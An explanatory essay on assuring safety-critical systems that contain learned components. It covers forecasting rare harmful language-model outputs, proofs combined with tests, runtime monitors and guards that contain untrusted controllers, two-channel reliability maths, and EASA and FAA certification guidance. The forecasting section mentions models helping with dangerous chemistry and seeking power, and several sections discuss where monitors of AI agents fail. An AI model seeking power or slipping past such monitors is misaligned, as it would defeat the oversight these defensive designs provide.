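Language models give randomised answers, so each test query has some probability of producing a harmful response. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated this probability for each query, even when it was tiny. They found that the highest probability in a set of queries rises predictably as the set grows, and used this trend to forecast the highest probability in much larger sets.

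Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁸ (one in 100 million) chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 10,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. Multiplying the number of queries by 100 has halved the exponent. If the trend continues, the worst of a million queries will have a 10⁻² chance, and developers should expect to see the behaviour in use even if it never appeared in their tests.

The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the researchers had tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power. This extrapolation is much better tested than Butler and Finelli's for program A1, which covered eleven orders of magnitude. But it depends on future queries coming from the same distribution and on the rarest cases following the same trend as less rare ones. A response that only one phrase triggers would not affect the trend until somebody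 used that phrase. The method also doesn't transfer directly to a controller that always gives the same command for the same input. The controller's developers would have to extrapolate another quantity, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle on each trip.

### Dividing the work between proofs and tests

A proof can exceed ultra-high reliability for a narrow claim, because it rules out every failure within its stated inputs. To draw a conclusion about accidents from it, engineers must assume that the property, the model of the vehicle and the range of inputs match the real world. The search methods likewise need a simulator that contains every important kind of failure at the right frequency. Tests can support these assumptions, but none of the methods can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion without relying on the assumptions well beyond what tests can check.

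Combining proofs with tests reduces the amount of testing needed but does not eliminate it. Suppose a collision-avoidance system may fail in at most one encounter in a billion, and engineers have proved that it can't fail in ordinary encounters. If one encounter in 10,000 is unusual, the system meets the target if it fails in at most one in 100,000 of the unusual ones. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 failure-free tests of unusual encounters, instead of the three billion tests needed without the proof.

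However, aircraft would need three billion real encounters to meet 300,000 unusual ones. The engineers would save time only by simulating the unusual encounters, and a record of a million real encounters would contain only about 100 unusual ones to check the simulator against.

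## Can a simple monitor carry the safety claim, and what do authorities accept?

Engineers can assume that a learned policy will sometimes behave badly and limit the consequences with a simpler component called a *runtime monitor*. It checks the policy's actions while the system runs and switches to a conventional fallback if they become dangerous. Proofs and searches for rare failures, by contrast, are meant to show that the policy itself behaves well. With this design, only the monitor, the switch and the fallback need the strictest assurance, and engineers already have methods for assuring small conventional programs.

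### How a monitor contains an untrusted controller

A monitor can keep the lane-keeping car safe even if nobody knows the network's weights. Suppose the car must stay within 2.5 metres of the lane's centre, and its steering can turn at most five degrees either way. As in the earlier proof, each degree moves the car 0.1 metres sideways before the next decision, and wind can push it up to 0.3 metres further. The car therefore moves outwards by at most 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 metres per step, whatever angle the network computes.

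The monitor therefore lets the network steer only while the car is within 1.7 metres of the centre. Further out, a one-line rule takes over and steers back by two degrees for each metre of distance. From a distance x, this rule leaves the car at most 0.8x + 0.3 metres from the centre one step later, so a car that starts at the 2.5-metre limit ends the step at most 2.3 metres away.

This guarantee holds for any set of weights, so it still holds after retraining. But it depends on the wind limit and the accuracy of the position sensor. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.2 metres, the monitor has to take over at 1.5 metres instead of 1.7.

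US Air Force F-16 fighters have used a similar arrangement since 2014, with the pilot in place of the untrusted controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g.

Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres a second. If rolling upright takes one second, it loses 100 metres of height. A circular pull-up with a net acceleration of 4 g, or 39 metres per second squared, then loses another

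200² / 39 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 140 metres.

The system has to act at least 240 metres above the ground, plus a margin for map errors. The calculation would be the same if a neural network were flying.

The standards body ASTM International made this arrangement a formal practice for unmanned aircraft, F3269, in 2017. The 2021 edition covers aircraft systems more generally. It calls the untrusted part a "complex function", whether or not that part was trained on data. Developers surround the complex function with a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions and a component that checks incoming data.

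### Multiplying a failure by an imperfection

If the monitor and its fallback count as one channel and the learned controller as another, an accident requires both channels to fail on the same demand. Engineers can't simply multiply the two failure probabilities, because a situation that defeats one channel may also defeat the other, as with coincident failures in multi-version programming. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) derives a different product of probabilities that avoids this problem.

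Let p be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let q be the probability that the simple channel, B, is *imperfect*, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand that it could meet in use. Since B can fail only if it is imperfect,

P(A and B both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p × q.

If p is 10⁻⁴ and q is 10⁻³, the pair fails on at most

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

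of demands, or one in ten million. Testing A to 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence. Testing the pair directly to 10⁻⁷ would take 30 million.

The multiplication is valid because A's failure on a given demand is independent of whether B contains a fault. B either has a fault or doesn't, regardless of the demand. Learning that B has a fault therefore gives no reason to expect a given demand to be harder for A, whereas learning that B failed on that demand does, because the demand was probably a hard one.

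The formula also covers the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails on every demand on which A fails. The pair then fails with probability p if B is imperfect and never fails if B is perfect, so its overall failure probability is exactly p × q.

In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood extend the argument to continuous control, such as fly-by-wire systems, by replacing p with a failure rate per hour. The only failure they consider is a computer finishing a calculation too late. Channel A runs the full software, and developers estimate its longest running time from measurements. Channel B runs only the critical tasks, and developers calculate an upper limit on its running time from models of the code and processor.

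A correct calculation covers the slowest case, which measurements may miss. It is therefore plausible that Channel B will never miss a deadline. The calculation can still be wrong, for example if the processor's manual contains an error.

### What an assessor doesn't know about p and q

The product p × q applies when both numbers are known, but an assessor has to estimate them, and the estimates may depend on each other. Littlewood and Rushby therefore separate *aleatory* uncertainty (chance in the world) from *epistemic* uncertainty (the assessor's incomplete knowledge of the world).

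Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the developers understood the hazards, in which case p and q are both practically zero. If the developers misunderstood them, p is 10⁻³ and q is 10⁻². The average values are still 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but the expected failure probability of the pair is

0.1 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶.

This is ten times the product of the averages, because the same misunderstanding would make both channels worse.

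Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by giving such shared causes their own probability, C, and assuming that both channels always fail when one occurs. The expected failure probability of the pair is then

C + (1 − C) × p × q,

where p and q are the assessor's average values for cases without a shared cause. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter that summarises the argument, works through an example with p and q both at 10⁻³. It sets C at 10⁻⁵, the lowest figure that British nuclear practice allows anyone to claim for common-cause faults. The result is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

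With the same C, a p of 10⁻⁴ and a q of 10⁻³ give 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, about 100 times the original 10⁻⁷. Making the controller ten times more reliable would lower this figure by less than 1%. Developers would gain far more by checking the requirements and sensors that both channels share.

Burns and Littlewood argue that an assessor's doubts about the timing of the two channels can be independent. But they assume that the deadlines are correct, and a deadline too long for stable flight would affect both channels.

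The value of q also needs evidence. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a method's track record, a developer would need 998 perfect monitors in a row to reach q = 10⁻³, and nobody can observe that a past monitor was perfect. So the evidence has to come mainly from simplicity and proof. The chapter on Littlewood and Rushby's approach lists what could still go wrong, including an unsound proof tool and a wrong or incomplete specification, and describes a q of about 10⁻³ as achievable.

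Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, points out that a probability of perfection can mean two things. It can be the share of perfect programs among all those that a development process might produce, or an assessor's confidence in one particular program. Zhao also proposes a weaker claim, *quasi-perfection*, for software whose failure probability is practically zero. If an assessor is 99.9% confident that the monitor fails on no more than one in ten million demands, the limit for the pair becomes at most

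10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ + 10⁻⁷ = 2 × 10⁻⁷.

A claim of quasi-perfection costs little here, and one extremely rare fault doesn't invalidate it.

The controller's reliability matters too. The mobile robot described earlier failed in 15% of its individual actions. If each action counts as a demand, a monitor with q = 10⁻³ would give a limit of only 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. To reach 10⁻⁷, q would have to be below 10⁻⁶.

### When is a simple monitor possible?

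Engineers must first be able to define a safe region. Rueß and Burton do this for automatic emergency braking with a *safety envelope*, a set of states that the car never leaves if the system brakes correctly. For a stationary obstacle, the calculation is easy. A car travelling at 20 metres a second that starts braking after 0.1 seconds and slows by 6 metres per second squared needs

20 × 0.1 + 20² / (2 × 6) ≈ 35 metres

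to stop. The monitor must brake before the gap is any shorter. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the car is already outside the envelope, and even a perfect monitor can't prevent the collision. To allow for this, engineers need assumptions about what pedestrians might do. Rueß and Burton count uncertainty about the envelope itself among the unsolved problems of operating in open environments.

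The monitor also needs trustworthy measurements. If it gets the distance to a pedestrian from the same neural network as the controller, one missed detection makes both fail. A separate radar is better, but it may not distinguish a child from a bin. Learned components are most attractive where conventional sensing is weak. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) cites perception in poor visibility as a task that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. A conventional monitor for that task may be hard to build for the same reason.

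The fallback must also be able to reach a safe state. A reactor can shut down and a robot arm can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. A car can stop safely in a car park, but stopping in a freeway lane may be dangerous. A person can't always take over either. Rueß and Burton note that emergency braking has to act faster than a human can react.

Unnecessary takeovers can cause accidents, as when MCAS overrode the pilots in the 737 MAX accidents. If a monitor takes over by mistake once in 10,000 hours and one such takeover in 1,000 causes an accident, the monitor adds 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour. Littlewood and Rushby therefore analyse both monitors that act when they shouldn't and monitors that fail to act when they should. The F-16 system's designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not impede" the pilot above avoiding collisions.

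These requirements are much easier to meet for narrow physical limits, such as a minimum distance, a maximum speed or a height above terrain, than for open-ended tasks. Nobody can write a formula that separates safe from unsafe actions for an AI agent that manages a company's email and files. A conventional program can still block payments above a limit or deny access to certain files, but judging whether a message is harmful usually takes another language model, which may make some of the same mistakes. There may also be no safe state to return to after the agent sends the message.

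### Bloomfield and Rushby's case for guards

Bloomfield and Rushby favour this kind of architecture for AI systems in general. In *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they argue that engineers must thoroughly understand how a critical component behaves, and they consider this infeasible for components built with machine learning. They would therefore trust these components as little as possible and surround them with layers of simpler guards, some conventional and highly assured. They contrast this with the "trustworthy" approach, which tries to assure the learned components themselves.

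*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) says that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that everyday methods do not scale to that level of rigour. It also raises the concern that developers of AI safety frameworks draw the system boundary too narrowly. The boundary matters for a monitor because its safety depends on the sensors, the fallback and the surroundings as well as its code.

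Many guards need learned perception too. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and see a continuum between the two approaches. To reduce how much a guard relies on perception, they suggest using diverse methods and dividing the operating conditions into small domains that engineers can assess separately. These measures may reduce accidents, but they weaken the two-channel argument. Nobody can plausibly claim that a network that recognises pedestrians is perfect, so an assessor would have to estimate how often the guard and the controller fail together, which Littlewood and Rushby's argument was meant to make unnecessary.

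A guard also protects only against hazards that somebody has specified. A collision monitor might have done nothing when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, because the cars were not about to hit anything. To enforce a rule about school buses, the guard would have to recognise the bus, its lights and its stop arm.

Cautious limits also make the system less useful because the fallback will take over often, and developers will be under commercial pressure to relax them. Even so, a safety argument based on a guard can remain valid after the network's weights change, unlike one based on testing the network.

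### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation regulators have so far concentrated on how developers build and check learned components. In March 2024 EASA issued the second version of a *Concept Paper* on machine learning. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them under human supervision. It is not binding, but companies can use it to prepare for certification while EASA writes formal rules.

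EASA's general principle is that a system with a learned component should be at least as safe as an equivalent conventional one. Because the agency has little operational experience with such systems, it will at first accept only applications in which the learned component contains no level A or B software. It also excludes networks that continue to learn in use. For unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels, it allows nothing above level D.

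The limit seems to favour monitored designs. If a level A monitor can stop a network's errors from causing a catastrophe, those errors have less severe effects. But EASA also forbids developers from reducing the assurance level of items within a learned component, so it is unclear how far EASA would accept this reasoning.

The rules are still changing. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, in response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

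In June 2026 the agency also released a proposed third version of the concept paper, and consultation closed on 12 August. The new version adds *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and systems that operate with a remote human or none at all (EASA, 2026). The first addition matters for learned policies because developers often train controllers by reinforcement learning.

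The industry standard is also unfinished. Since 2019, a joint committee of EUROCAE and the US standards body SAE International has been working on guidance for aircraft systems that contain machine learning (ED-324/ARP6983). In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A separate report on how reinforcement learning fits the standard is due in June 2027.

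The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan rather than a set of acceptance criteria. It distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed after training, from learning systems, which keep changing in use. The agency intends to proceed step by step, starting with lower-risk applications, and to rely on industry standards where it can. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

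### What learning assurance requires

For conventional software, developers trace each line of code to a requirement. For trained networks, EASA replaces this tracing with *learning assurance*, a set of planned and documented checks on the data, the training and the finished model. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) describes a W-shaped process in which developers write requirements, prepare the data, train the model and verify it. They then implement the model on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because changes such as rounding the weights can alter its behaviour.

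Developers first define the *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which the component should work. For a camera that guides landings, this might include distance from the runway, time of day and visibility. They then collect three separate datasets for training the model, choosing between versions of it and running the final test. In safety-related applications, the test set must share no data points with the other two and should ideally come from real operations. If developers use the test errors to improve the model, they may need a new test set.

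EASA asks developers to check whether the data are accurate, complete and representative, and to trace every item to its source. One way to check completeness is to divide each operating parameter into bands and count the examples in each combination of bands. Six parameters with ten bands each give a million combinations. An image also contains details that these parameters leave out, and EASA acknowledges that nobody can list all possible backgrounds. The check still relies heavily on expert judgement.

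Developers must also test the model with noisy, unusual and deliberately misleading inputs, and monitor whether inputs during operation fall outside the intended domain. Such monitoring is fairly simple when the input is a few numbers and much harder when it is an image. If developers duplicate a learned function for reliability, EASA wants evidence that the copies' errors are uncorrelated. Tests can provide this evidence for frequent errors but not for very rare ones, as is the case for separately trained networks in general.

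### A generalisation bound, worked through

EASA also asks developers for a *generalisation bound*, a limit on the gap between a model's error rate on its training data and its error rate in use. One of the formulas it gives is

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N].

N is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted probability that an unlucky sample makes the limit wrong. The *VC dimension*, d, measures the complexity of the family of models. For models that answer yes or no, it is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the family can produce every possible combination of answers.

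Suppose d is 1,000, N is one million and δ is 5%. Then

√[(1,000 × ln(2,000) + ln(20)) / 1,000,000] ≈ √0.0076 ≈ 0.087.

A model that is wrong on 1% of its training images could therefore be wrong on up to 9.7% of images in use. The next table shows how this limit changes with dataset size and model complexity.

| VC dimension (d) | Training examples (N) | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 8.7 percentage points |
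| 1,000 | 17 billion | 0.1 percentage points |
| 1 million | 1 million | 83 percentage points |

For the most complex model, the limit is almost useless. Real networks usually perform far better than such limits suggest, but the formula cannot show this. EASA concedes that the limits for large models are often too loose unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data.

It points instead to limits based on a separate test set, which do not depend on the model's complexity. If the model makes no errors on that set, such a limit is the same as the rule for failure-free testing, so it still requires long tests. Both kinds of limit also assume that the data in use follow the same distribution as the samples. They apply to the average over all inputs, so a model can satisfy them and still fail every time in some rare situation.

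### Does any authority require a demonstrated failure rate?

None of these documents sets a fixed failure rate that every learned component must demonstrate by testing. EASA comes closest. When a safety assessment needs numbers for a learned component, EASA says the developers' performance measures should provide a conservative estimate of how often each kind of failure occurs. By contrast, it notes that the reliability of conventional software is "not quantified per se".

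EASA outlines how developers could produce this estimate. They would measure the model's error rate, add a margin for the generalisation gap and convert the result into a probability for each kind of failure. They would then calculate how software that processes the model's output changes that probability. For example, a filter that compares successive images may remove isolated errors. EASA acknowledges that connecting machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

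The initial exclusion of levels A and B makes these numbers easier to support. Level C corresponds to failure conditions limited to about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 copies running in parallel could complete in just over four months. EASA does not prescribe such a test, but it would be feasible, unlike the three-billion-hour test needed for a catastrophic condition.

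For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization published a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full international standard. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from the hazards of the whole vehicle, manage the data throughout development, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitor the system after release. They set the numerical targets themselves and must justify them for each vehicle function.
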